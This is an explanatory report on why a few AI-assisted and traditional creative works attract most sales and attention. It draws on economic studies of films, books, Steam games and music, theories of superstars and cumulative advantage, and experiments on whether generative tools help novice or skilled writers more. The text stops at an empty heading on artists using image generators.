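# Why some AI-generated creative works become popular while most go unnoticed: skill, prompting and the economics of attention

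## Background: AI-made works and the older pattern of success in books, films and games

A generative tool is software that produces text, images, sound, video or game material from an instruction. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, writers, musicians, film-makers and game developers have started using such tools for everything from book covers to whole novels. The tools reduce the time and money needed to make a new work, so more people release more works. Most of those works find almost no audience, while a few sell in large numbers or draw millions of views.

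One question is whether generative tools add more to the work of skilled creators or to that of novices. Another is whether audiences take up AI-made works as unevenly as they took up books, films and games before such tools existed. Answering the second question requires knowing how uneven those markets already were, which economists had measured in some detail well before 2023.

### Prompts, AI-made works and skill

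A prompt is the instruction a person gives a generative tool, together with any examples or reference material. It can be a single line or a plot outline with character notes and three sample chapters.

An AI-made work is a creative work in which a generative tool produced a substantial part, but "substantial" has no agreed meaning. People use the tools to very different degrees. One novelist may only ask for a grammar check, another may have the tool draft scenes and then rewrite the best ones, and someone else may publish whatever a short prompt returns. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study of self-published novels on Amazon, sets the threshold at 25% of the text, so a novel with a fifth of its text from a chatbot would fall below it.

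Suppose readers score a novice's story at 4 out of 10 and an experienced writer's at 8. If both writers use a tool and the scores move to 6 and 8.5, the tool has narrowed the gap, which is called a levelling effect. If the scores move to 4.5 and 9.5, the tool has widened the gap, which is called a skill-complementing effect. An experimenter can tell the two apart by deciding who gets the tool. In a real market people decide that for themselves, and those who choose a tool may differ from those who don't. A writer in a hurry, for example, might have written a weak book even without the tool. Author selection is a difference in results that comes from who uses the tools rather than from the tools themselves.

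### Stand-ins for popularity

Researchers rarely have a direct record of how many people read, watched or played something. They use stand-ins, each with its own fault.

Book sales figures depend heavily on which works and which months a researcher counts. One widely repeated claim is that half of all books sell no more than a dozen copies. In *No, most books don't sell only a dozen copies*, Willison relays a correction from Kristen McLean of BookScan, the company that tracks US print sales. McLean found that 14.7% of new titles from the ten largest publishers sold fewer than 12 copies. A related figure, that most books sell 99 copies, came from one year's sales of every book in the system, including old titles well past their peak sales.

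Many shops publish sales ranks but not sales figures. Economists then estimate sales from rank, commonly by assuming that sales are proportional to one divided by the rank, so that the top book sells a hundred times as much as the hundredth. Waldfogel and Reimers (2012), in *Storming the Gatekeepers*, tested this assumption on the weekly bestseller list of the newspaper *USA Today*. The relationship that best fitted the newspaper's annual rankings was flatter. They estimated that the top book sold about 34 times as much as the hundredth in 2010 and about 64 times as much in 2011. The simple rule therefore exaggerates concentration, at least near the top of the list. A book's rank also depends on the competition that week. Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Success in books*, describe a diet book, *Grain Brain*, that had its highest sales in December but still dropped off the *New York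 Times* list because other books were also selling well.

Counts of ratings or reviews are a convenient measure of audience size because they are public for nearly every work. Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, measured a film's audience by the number of people who had rated it on the film database IMDb. That number closely tracks box-office revenue for films that played in cinemas, but it can't be checked this way for other films. For PC games, analysts estimate sales by multiplying the number of reviews on Steam, Valve's online games shop. According to Into Indie Games' *How much money do Steam games make?*, a game sells between 30 and 150 copies for each review, with a median near 60. GameDiscoverCo's *Steam 'reviews to sales' ratio, Oct. 2022* (2022) used sales and review counts reported by developers, and the ratio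 ran from 36 to 59 for four very large games. Such multipliers are good enough for sorting thousands of games into size classes, but they give poor estimates for any single game.

A song can be played many times and earn its writer very little. Waldfogel quotes the musician David Lowery, whose song got a million plays on the streaming service Pandora and earned him $16.89. Box-office revenue is also an incomplete measure of film income, since it made up only about 18% of Hollywood's total revenue in the early 2000s.

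### Telling which works are AI-made

The most common way to identify AI-made books is with a detector, a program that estimates from the text (or, for music, the audio) whether a generative tool produced it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used one in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* to find Amazon books that contain AI text. Detectors wrongly flag some human works and miss some AI-made ones, particularly where a person has rewritten the output. The false alarms matter most when AI-made works are rare. If 100 of 1,000 books are AI-made, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 90 AI-made books and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged books are mistakes. If half of the books are AI-made, the same detector is wrong about only one flagged book in nineteen. Both kinds of error put books in the wrong group, so if the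 errors are unrelated to sales, the measured difference in sales between AI-made and other books is smaller than the true one.

Relying on creators to disclose their AI use produces hardly any false positives, since few people would claim AI use that never happened, but it misses works whose creators say nothing. None of the 14,419 novels in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* came with a statement about whether AI was used, yet the detector found substantial AI text in a large share of them. Creators who disclose AI use, usually through a label the audience can see, may also differ in other ways from those who use AI without saying so.

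Official counts come from a regulator, a registry or a platform that publishes a total. Each body uses its own definition of what to count, and works that nobody filed are left out. The counts are usually published without a list of titles, so outsiders cannot match the works to their audiences.

A researcher who knows whether each work is AI-made and how popular it is can compare AI-made works' share of new releases with their share of attention, measured by sales, plays or views.

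### Heavy-tailed distributions

In a heavy-tailed distribution most works get very little and a few get so much that they dominate the total. Ten invented novels illustrate it:

| Novel | Copies sold | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9,012 | 90.1% |
| B | 700 | 7.0% |
| C | 150 | 1.5% |
| D | 60 | 0.6% |
| E | 30 | 0.3% |
| F | 20 | 0.2% |
| G | 12 | 0.12% |
| H | 8 | 0.08% |
| I | 5 | 0.05% |
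| J | 3 | 0.03% |

The ten novels sold 10,000 copies in total, so the mean is 1,000. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth novels, is 25. The mean is forty times the median, and nine of the ten novels fall below the mean. Without novel A, the mean drops to 110, while the median drops only from 25 to 20. In Valve's *Research notes*, staff explain that they prefer the median when studying new games because a few very large earners would otherwise hide how ordinary games are doing.

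Economists often summarize such a table with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every work sells equally and approaches 1 when a single work accounts for all sales. For the ten novels it is 0.87. A hit is a work at the very top of the distribution, but researchers use different cutoffs.

### Films

De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, collected the North American box-office takings of 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. In constant dollars of the early 1980s, the mean film took $17.0 million and the median film $6.9 million. 71% of the films took less than the mean. About 78% failed to cover their production budgets from cinemas alone, and the median film lost $3.8 million.

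Only about 8% of films took more than $40 million. Above that mark, De Vany and Walls fitted a Pareto curve, on which the chance of exceeding x million dollars is (x/40)^−1.91. A film that has passed $40 million therefore has a 27% chance of passing $80 million, and one that has passed $80 million has the same chance of passing $160 million. Under a bell curve, each doubling would be far less likely than the last. When the exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite, meaning that the measured spread keeps growing as more films are added, and from this they conclude that revenue forecasts have "zero precision". That is a strong conclusion to draw from an exponent so close to 2. If 8% of their sample lies above $40 million, they fitted the curve to only about 160 films, so the exponent could easily be above 2 within the usual margin of error, though revenues would still be lopsided.

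A film's budget and stars affected its chances of success but did not determine the outcome. *Waterworld* cost $175 million, had a major star and opened on more than 2,000 screens. *Home Alone* had a much smaller budget and no stars, and opened on about half as many screens, but it kept gaining screens until its eighth week and took in nearly four times as much. Star presence, genre, rating, year and whether the film was a sequel together explained only 12% of the variation in profit.

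Waldfogel got a rather different result from 34,279 films. Facts known before release, such as the budget and the actors' earlier successes, explained 57% of the variation in audience size, compared with 21% for books and 11% for television series. The studies disagree partly because they tried to predict different things. A big budget attracts viewers, but it also has to be subtracted from revenue to calculate profit. Waldfogel's films also range from tiny productions to blockbusters, which are easy to tell apart in advance.

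His Gini coefficients were 0.938 for films, 0.935 for television series and 0.806 for books. The book figure leaves out the enormous number of titles that never reached the weekly top 150, so it isn't evidence that readers spread their attention more evenly than film audiences.

### Books and PC games

Yucesoy and colleagues followed all 4,493 hardcovers on the *New York Times* fiction and nonfiction lists from August 2008 to March 2016. American publishers released more than 100,000 new titles a year, and fewer than 500, or under half a percent, made the lists. Sales were also uneven among the bestsellers. Most sold between 10,000 and 100,000 copies in their first year, but Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol* sold 3 million and one memoir sold fewer than 5,000. About a quarter of the titles appeared for a single week, and ten of the 2,468 novels lasted more than a year.

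Between 2013 and 2019, the number of games released on Steam each year grew much faster than the number of successes. Valve counts how many new games earn at least $10,000 in their first two weeks, which usually leads to $20,000 to $60,000 over a year. GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 1,100 Steam games earned at least $10k within two weeks* reports that nearly 1,000 games did this in 2018 and more than 1,100 in 2019. Valve presented the trend as good news. Game World Observer, a games-industry news site, pointed out that the number of such games had tripled since 2013, while yearly releases had risen from 507 to 8,128. These figures imply that roughly seven in ten new games passed the mark in 2013 and about one in seven in 2019. The proportions are approximate because the release counts come from the tracking site Steam Spy and the earnings from Valve, but the share clearly fell.

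The marketing blog How To Market A Game estimated that the median 2019 release had grossed $1,136 in its lifetime. 80 Level's *70 Games Released in 2022 Have Earned Over $1 Million on Steam* reported that 80% of 2021 releases grossed less than $5,000 and 1.16% grossed more than $1 million. For every 10,000 games, then, the top 116 grossed at least $116 million in total, while the bottom 8,000 grossed less than $40 million. The top 1.16% therefore grossed at least 2.9 times as much as the bottom 80% combined.

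### What self-publishing did to books

The cost of releasing a book had already fallen suddenly once. Authors used to need a contract with a publishing house to reach many readers. Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader in November 2007, and its self-publishing service let authors upload books themselves and keep 70% of the price. Waldfogel and Reimers report that self-published titles in the United States rose from 83,751 in 2008 to 235,625 in 2011. Electronic titles rose from about 8,000 to about 87,000.

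Books that began as self-published works did not appear on the *USA Today* bestseller list before 2011. By mid-2012 they held about a tenth of its places, and about 30% of those in romance. The list's fixed number of places was also going to more books. About 1,000 to 1,100 different titles appeared on it each year between 1994 and 2000, compared with about 1,400 in 2011.

An individual author's chance of success remained very small. If a tenth of the roughly 1,300 titles on the 2012 list had begun as self-published books, that would be 130 successes, or about one for every 1,800 of the 235,625 books that authors had self-published the year before. Waldfogel and Reimers estimate that E. L. James's *Fifty Shades* trilogy alone sold 13.2 million copies between 2010 and late 2012, about three quarters of their estimated total for all the originally self-published books on the list.

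These sales estimates are rough. The tables in the 2012 draft imply that originally self-published books made up nearly a fifth of the listed titles' sales in 2012, but its summary gives a tenth. *Storming the gatekeepers* (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2015), the journal version, also gives a tenth, by 2013. "Originally self-published" includes books that a traditional publisher took over after they became popular, so some of the sales are partly due to a publisher's marketing and distribution.

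Waldfogel attributes the successes to publishers' poor predictions of sales. Because publishers often guess wrong, some of the books they reject would have been bestsellers, and cheap publishing lets readers find them. If publishers could predict sales perfectly, every rejected book would sell less than the weakest accepted one, and publishing the rejected books would add little value. Waldfogel's explanation implies that a large increase in new works should produce more hits even if the typical new work fails. Whether generative tools repeat this pattern depends on whether the works they add resemble the manuscripts publishers used to reject, which people had cared enough to write.

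Average earnings or attention per work can also fall when the number of works grows faster than demand, which is called dilution. Waldfogel found something close to this among American creative workers before generative AI. Their total earnings were rising while average earnings per worker were falling, though he could not tell how much of the fall was simply due to part-timers joining.

The number of new e-books was still growing when the chatbots arrived. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Amazon gained between 80,000 and 100,000 new e-books a month from January 2020 to mid-2021 and about 120,000 a month by late 2022. Some of the later increase might have happened without generative tools.

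### The baseline before 2023

| Works counted | Near the bottom | At the top | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films in North American cinemas, 1984–1996 | 25% took under $1.2 million | Top 1% took very roughly 10–15% of revenue | Calculated from De Vany and Walls |
| New books from the ten largest US publishers | 14.7% sold fewer than 12 copies | No figure for the top 1% | Willison |
| All US trade books on sale, 2011 | No figure | About 0.05% of titles took about 5% of copies | Calculated from Waldfogel and Reimers and Yucesoy and colleagues |
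| Games released on Steam in 2021 | 80% grossed under $5,000 | Top 1.16% took at least 2.9 times as much as the bottom 80% | Calculated from 80 Level |

The film estimate extends the Pareto curve to the top 1% of films. The lower end of its range caps each film's takings at $250 million, about the highest value that De Vany and Walls fitted, and the upper end has no cap. The figure for all trade books is the estimated sales of the 1,455 titles on the 2011 *USA Today* list divided by total sales, assuming about 3 million books in print. For games, the closest figure to a true top-1% share is a 2026 estimate, reported by Game World Observer, of 84.6% of all earnings on Steam. It covers the whole catalogue, including games from after 2022, so it does not isolate the earlier period.

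The figures in each column are not directly comparable, because they cover different selections of works and measure success differently. The film figures include only films that a distributor had agreed to pay for and leave out the thousands that never reached a cinema, whereas by 2021 Steam listed hobbyists' first attempts alongside large studios' releases. That difference alone would make films look less lopsided than games. The measures also vary between box-office takings over a cinema run, copies sold, and outsiders' estimates of gross revenue. Even figures from a single shop may not be comparable. Valve's analysts wanted to compare the median game of 2019 with those of all earlier years, but they used only 2018 because the shop's rules for admitting games had changed, and the median game under one set of rules was "nothing like the median game" under another.

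## Theory: why a few works take most of the attention

Economists and sociologists have several explanations for why films, books and games sell so unevenly. Some are based on differences in quality, and others mostly on luck. A generative tool that improves a novice's work should bring the novice a larger audience if audiences reward quality, but it should help much less if a hit depends mainly on which work people happen to notice first.

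### Rosen: small differences in quality

Sherwin Rosen's article "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) starts from the facts that some artists are more talented than others and that copying their work costs almost nothing. Before recording, the best singer could fill only one hall a night, so lesser singers had audiences too. With recordings, every listener can hear the best singer for about the price of the second best. If listeners agree on who is best, a singer who is only slightly better can take nearly the whole market.

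A larger audience doesn't always bring more income. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) gives an example based on work by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two listeners would each pay up to $1 to hear singer A and up to $2 to hear singer B. If each singer can serve only one listener, A earns $1 and B earns $2. Once copying is free, B can serve both listeners, but if she charges $1.50, A can attract both by charging 25 cents. B can't safely charge more than $1, so she earns $2 in total, the same as before, with twice the audience. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) also argues that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings.

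Rosen's argument applies better to attention than to income, particularly on streaming services and free video sites. Viewers there pay the same whatever they watch, so a lower price can't draw them to a weaker work.

### Adler: knowing what other people know

Moshe Adler thinks many artists have enough talent to be stars but only a few can be popular at once. His explanation, first published in 1985, is that people enjoy art more when they know more about it. Someone who has watched four seasons of a series gets more out of the fifth. They also learn about the series from friends and the press, which is easier if it is popular. Economists call this accumulated knowledge consumption capital, and Günther Schulze's chapter in *A handbook of cultural economics* (2003) describes art as "positively addictive" for this reason. People therefore prefer a work that others know, even if an unknown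 one is just as good.

In Adler's model, people first choose at random among equally talented artists. One artist gets slightly ahead by chance, other people switch to her because she is more popular, and her lead grows. Some artists try to buy the early lead. Authors have bought copies of their own books to get onto bestseller lists, and musicians have paid disc jockeys to play their records. Audiences then conclude that the star must be more talented, but the comparison is unfair because they know her work far better than her rivals'.

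Talent is hard to measure, which makes the two theories hard to test. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that better voices sold more records. But sales differed less than voice quality did, whereas Rosen's theory implies they should differ more. Schulze objected that rock and folk listeners may not care about harmonic quality. Better evidence comes from the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, where pianists perform in random order. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order affected the results, and that pianists who did well had more success afterwards. Some of that later success was therefore due to a lucky draw. Audiences may have wanted to hear the pianists that others were hearing, as Adler suggests, or they may have mistaken the result for a measure of talent.

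### Cumulative advantage

Adler's model is one example of cumulative advantage, in which early popularity makes a work more visible and therefore more popular. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give two reasons why people choose what is already popular. The first, which Adler also gives, is that people like to share what they read and hear. The second is that listeners treat popularity as a sign of quality because they don't have time to sample everything. Major record labels alone release about 6,500 albums a year.

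In a simple model, two equally good songs start with one play each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the plays so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either song, but the second chooses the leading song with a probability of two thirds. After thousands of plays, the shares settle down because one more play hardly changes them. Every final split is equally likely, so in one run out of five a single song ends up with more than 90% of the plays. If listeners ignored each other and chose at random, the split would almost always be close to even.

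Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that the success of recording artists follows the distribution that this kind of process produces. According to Adler, Schulze replied that listeners choosing on talent could produce the same distribution. The concentration of sales among a few artists is therefore poor evidence for either explanation.

### Caves: nobody knows

In *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries* (2006), Richard Caves writes that producers can't tell how much buyers will value a creative work until it is finished and on sale, and by then they have already spent the money. He names this property after the screenwriter William Goldman's remark that "nobody knows anything". Eight publishers turned down the first *Harry Potter* book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months.

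Caves doesn't dismiss forecasting, since a hit pays so much that even a slightly better guess is worth a lot. Film companies also limit their losses by paying in stages and keeping the right to cancel, as Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology* explains. Someone who can make a whole work cheaply with a generative tool has less need for either method and can release it and see what happens.

A hit that nobody predicted isn't necessarily a matter of luck. A song may have some quality that would make it a hit every time, even if no executive noticed it beforehand. The explanations differ on what would happen if the same works came out a second time:

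| Explanation | If the same works came out again | Effect of improving one work |
|---|---|---|
| Rosen | The same works would win | Large near the top, where it may overtake a rival |
| Adler | Other works of similar quality could win | Small once the work is good enough |
| Cumulative advantage | Early leads would differ, and so would many winners | Better odds of an early lead |
| Caves | Could go either way | Hard to know before release |

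### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times. They built a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by unknown bands. They chose the bands by drawing about 200 at random from a music-hosting site and removing any that already had a following. A student-radio DJ and the music editor of a teen website recognized none of the remaining bands. Over two experiments, 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, visited the site, where they could listen to, rate and download the songs.

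In each experiment the researchers assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in each world saw them in a column with that world's most downloaded song at the top.

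Visitors were more likely to listen to songs that were already popular. In the first experiment, people in the eight worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second experiment, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment. In the second, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56 across the worlds and was 0.19 in the independent group.

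Different songs also did well in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. This difference was larger than that between two random halves of the independent group, so knowing more about the songs could not have removed it. The unpredictability was also about 50% greater in the second experiment than in the first, though that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

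The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The best songs also had the least predictable shares of downloads, so quality didn't determine which of them would win. However, a song's average rank across all eight worlds hardly changed between the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. Much of a song's success in any one world was due to luck, but most of that luck averaged out over eight. A skilled creator who releases many works might benefit from the same averaging, as long as one flop doesn't hurt the next release.

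A third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older people, found similar inequality but different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third. "Quality" in these experiments therefore means appeal to a particular audience. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole.

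In the second experiment, a song at the top of a column was both easier to find and visibly popular, so the results can't separate the two effects. Online shops usually combine them too. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and press coverage. Even their most unequal world was far less unequal than the book and film markets Waldfogel measured, which had Gini coefficients between 0.8 and 0.94. But a market of 48 songs, all from bands of similar standing, has less room for inequality.

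### Why more releases can help audiences

As Waldfogel argued about self-published books, cheaper production helps audiences most when producers can't predict hits, because some works they would have turned down become popular. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated the size of this benefit for recorded music. The number of new releases had tripled between 2000 and 2008 as costs fell. They estimated what listeners would lose if two thirds of the songs released in the United States in 2011 had never come out. They measured the loss in consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond the price they pay. Removing the songs with the lowest expected appeal, based on facts such as the artist's past sales and record label, caused a loss nearly 20 times as large as removing the songs that actually sold least.

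Scaling digital sales up to the whole US music market, they estimated that the average new song in their data earned $9,468. If labels could have predicted sales perfectly, the songs that came out only because costs fell would have earned no more than about $134 each, and listeners would barely have missed them. But the forecasting model explained only about a third of the variation in appeal, so some of the songs it ranked low became very popular.

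The factor of 20 depends on how well labels can predict success. Executives who have heard a song probably have information that isn't in the model, and better forecasts would make the benefit smaller. The benefit also depends on listeners being able to find the good songs among three times as many releases. Aguiar and Waldfogel think they can, because new artists and independent labels made up a growing share of the bestsellers.

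Digital recording and distribution made songs cheaper to release, but people still had to write them. Generative tools can do part of the creative work, so the works people make with them may be better or worse on average than earlier ones.

### More works of lower average quality

In Reimers and Waldfogel's simple model, people create a work when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost, so cheaper tools mean more works. "Quality" means whatever makes people choose a work. If the number of works doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the mix of quality stays the same, the new 200th-best work is as good as the old 100th-best, and audiences have more good works to choose from. If the number stays the same and average quality falls, the work at every rank gets worse. If the number rises while average quality falls, the result depends on which change is larger.

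To illustrate the last case, they draw 200,000 works from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000,000 works from the same curve with a mean of −0.5. They plot the results as curves; the expected counts below come from applying the normal distribution to their numbers.

| Works with quality above | 200,000 works, mean 0 | 1,000,000 works, mean −0.5 |
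|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 308,500 |
| 1 | 31,700 | 66,800 |
| 2 | 4,550 | 6,210 |
| 3 | 270 | 233 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |

There are more fairly good works after the change but fewer outstanding ones. The lower mean makes a quality above 2 about 3.7 times rarer, but there are five times as many works, so more of them exceed 2. A quality above 3 becomes about 5.8 times rarer, so fewer works exceed 3. The two effects balance at a quality of about 2.7, near the 740th-best work. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the work at a given rank as better after the change, but with their numbers this is true only for works ranked below about 740th.

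Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result at the top. If the mean falls by 0.4 instead of 0.5, the number of works above 3 rises to about 337. If the mean falls by 0.5 and the tools also make works more alike, reducing the standard deviation to 0.8, only about 890 works are above 2 and about 6 are above 3.

The result also depends on what happens to the works that people would have made anyway. In the illustration, the whole distribution moves down. Reimers and Waldfogel mention in a footnote that the later distribution may instead be a mixture of human works much like the earlier ones and works made with the tools. Suppose the original 200,000 works stay as they were and 800,000 weaker ones join them, bringing the overall mean to −0.5. If the added works have the same spread, about 386 works are above 3, compared with the original 270. With such a mixture, the added works can reduce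 the number of outstanding works only if they drive good creators out or lead them to make worse work.

In the model, consumer surplus is proportional to ln(1 + S), where S is the sum of e to the power of quality over all works. With the numbers in the table, S rises from about 330,000 to 1,000,000, but ln(1 + S) rises only from 12.7 to 13.8. Five times as many works therefore give audiences only about 9% more surplus. The gain is small because most of the added works compete with others that are about as good.

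### From skill to attention

The model also assumes that a work's audience is proportional to e to the power of its quality. Each extra point of quality then multiplies the audience by about 2.7, much as in Rosen's theory. Suppose that a tool raises the quality of a novice's work from 4 to 6 and an expert's from 7 to 8:

| | Quality before | Quality after | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
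| Novice | 4 | 6 | 55 | 403 |
| Expert | 7 | 8 | 1,097 | 2,981 |

The tool narrows the quality gap between the expert and the novice from three points to two. If total attention can grow, the expert still gains far more of it, about 1,884 units against the novice's 349. If total attention is fixed, the two creators compete for the same audience, and the expert's share falls from 95% to 88% even though their work has improved.

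An experiment can therefore find a levelling effect in quality while the gap in audience size grows. The exact numbers depend on the invented scale. Readers' scores out of 10 may not translate into audiences this way, and in a market with strong cumulative advantage, luck would also have a large effect on audience size.

### Why people keep releasing works

People keep making new works even though most earn next to nothing, partly because the average return can be good when the typical return is zero. If one game in 1,000 earns $1 million and the others earn nothing, the average is $1,000 per game. A developer who can make a game for $300 is then taking a reasonable gamble, even though 999 out of 1,000 developers lose their money. If a generative tool cuts the cost to $30, the gamble remains worthwhile until the average return falls below $30.

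Many people also enjoy the work itself. Caves lists "art for art's sake" among the basic properties of creative industries. Artists accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere, and there are always more would-be artists than paid jobs. The pleasure of creating, which economists call psychic income, doesn't depend on having a hit. This pleasure may be weaker for someone who only types a short prompt, but that person has given up much less time.

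Some people may overestimate their chances of success. Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that the incomes of stars draw too many people into the arts and sports, and that some of them neglect an ordinary education as a result. Caves notes that art teachers have good reason to talk about greatness but no reason to mention how rarely students achieve it. Rosen replied to Frank and Cook that people soon learn their own odds and quit if the odds are poor. His argument is weaker when failed creators lose little by trying again.

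### Fixed time and dilution

A new work can take part of its audience from other works, and its creator has no reason to consider that loss. People have limited time for reading, watching and playing. If total attention stays the same while the number of works rises fivefold, average attention per work falls by 80%. An existing work loses less if the new works are weaker. In Reimers and Waldfogel's illustration, with total attention fixed and each work's share proportional to e to the power of its quality, a work whose quality hasn't changed keeps about a third of its earlier audience.

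Total attention isn't completely fixed, because more choice may persuade some people to spend more time or money on creative works. Aguiar and Waldfogel's model of music sales uses a number between 0 and 1 to represent how much songs compete with each other rather than with everything else people could buy. At 1, new songs would take all their buyers from other songs. At the estimate they used, 0.751, tripling the catalogue with songs of the same mix of quality would raise total sales by at most about 31%, so average sales per song would fall by at least 56%.

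Adding new works dilutes their average earnings less if they can take sales from old ones. Aguiar and Waldfogel calculated that the average 2011 song would have earned $10,522 if only a random third of that year's songs had been released, compared with $9,468 when all of them were. Tripling the number of new songs reduced their average earnings by only 10%, so their total earnings were about 2.7 times as high, partly at the expense of songs from earlier years.

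Lower average earnings can also reduce quality later on. Suppose a novelist spends a year on each book and needs to earn $20,000 from it. If dilution lowers her expected earnings to $12,000, she may stop writing or write faster, while someone who makes a book in a weekend carries on.

When more works compete for the same hours, luck may also matter more, because each person samples a smaller share of them. The Music Lab experiments offer some support. People in the worlds of the third experiment listened to 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 in the second, and success was more predictable in the third. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed, though the third group was also older and had different tastes.

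## Experiments on skill: do experts or novices gain more from generative tools?

Experiments avoid the problem of author selection, but whether experts or novices gain more can still depend on how the experimenter measures a gain. In the earlier example, a tool raises the novice's work from 4 to 6 and the expert's from 7 to 8. Suppose these are now average scores out of 10, each person's scores follow a bell curve around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and a work must score above 9 to stand out. The tool also saves both people time.

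| Measure of the gain | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Points of quality | 2 | 1 |
| Percentage increase in quality | 50% | 14% |
| Chance that a work scores above 9 | From almost 0 to 0.1% | From 2% to 16% |
| Time per work | From 10 hours to 8 | From 10 hours to 5 |

Novices gain more in quality, while experts save more time and gain more in their chance of producing an outstanding work. That chance matters most to someone hoping for a hit, but researchers usually report average quality because measuring rare events requires a very large number of works.

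An experiment on who gains more needs both experts and novices, and people in each group must work with and without the tool. If everyone in the example used the tool, the expert would outscore the novice by 8 to 6, even though the novice had gained more points. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because some people do badly on the first task through bad luck and improve on the second whatever tools they use. A control group that never gets the tool shows how large this effect is.

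### Short stories and other short texts

The best-known evidence for levelling comes from a study of very short stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenage and young adult readers. One group worked alone, a second could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Access to up to five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 8.1% and their "usefulness" by 9.0%. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and might work as a published book.

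Before writing, participants took a test in which they listed ten words as different in meaning as possible. For low scorers, access to five ideas from GPT-4 raised their stories' novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%. Raters also found these stories up to 26.6% better written and up to 22.6% more enjoyable. The highest scorers hardly benefited, and the gap between the two groups practically closed. However, the test measures how far apart a person's word associations are, not their skill at writing fiction, and Doshi and Hauser did not seek out experienced writers. Their result compares more and less imaginative amateurs, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 could help a beginner write as well as a novelist.

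The stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another more. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised the average by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the ideas but readers as a group get less variety.

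In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with what they call ChatGPT-4.2, a later model than GPT-4. They asked 360 people, mostly economics students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could do it by thought alone. Of these, 212 had access to the chatbot and could use it however they liked. Access raised the average rating by about 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, but people who had access and sent no queries did no better than those without it. Ratings rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. Texts that shared more wording with the chatbot's replies received higher ratings.

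Scores on the same word test helped to predict ratings among the 148 people without the chatbot. Atzori and colleagues found no such relationship among those with it, and suggest that AI may partly make up for differences in creativity. But their estimate for the chatbot group is very imprecise, with a margin of error that includes the value for the group without AI, so the word-test score may still have mattered.

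The loss of variety depends on how people use the tool. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), researchers repeated the short-story experiment but had the model produce ideas in the roles of varied characters. The 97 stories showed no significant increase in similarity, and the margins of error rule out increases as large as those in the original experiment. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that in an experiment on writing metaphors, ideas from AI raised individual ratings but reduced variety across writers. Variety remained when the model only refined people's own ideas.

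In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent at each stage. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 stories. Non-expert judges rated the stories that AI produced alone as more creative than those that people produced alone, but the AI stories were less varied. When one person joined an otherwise all-AI team as the planner, the stories became more varied and were rated just as creative. When a person revised the AI's text instead, the stories also became more varied, but the judges rated them as less creative.

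An amateur might therefore get the highest rating by planning the story and letting the model write the sentences. That would narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled writers, because people who submit mostly the model's text have little chance to show their own skill. Li and colleagues did not test whether a professional editor would improve the model's text, which their participants made worse.

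### Artists using an image generator

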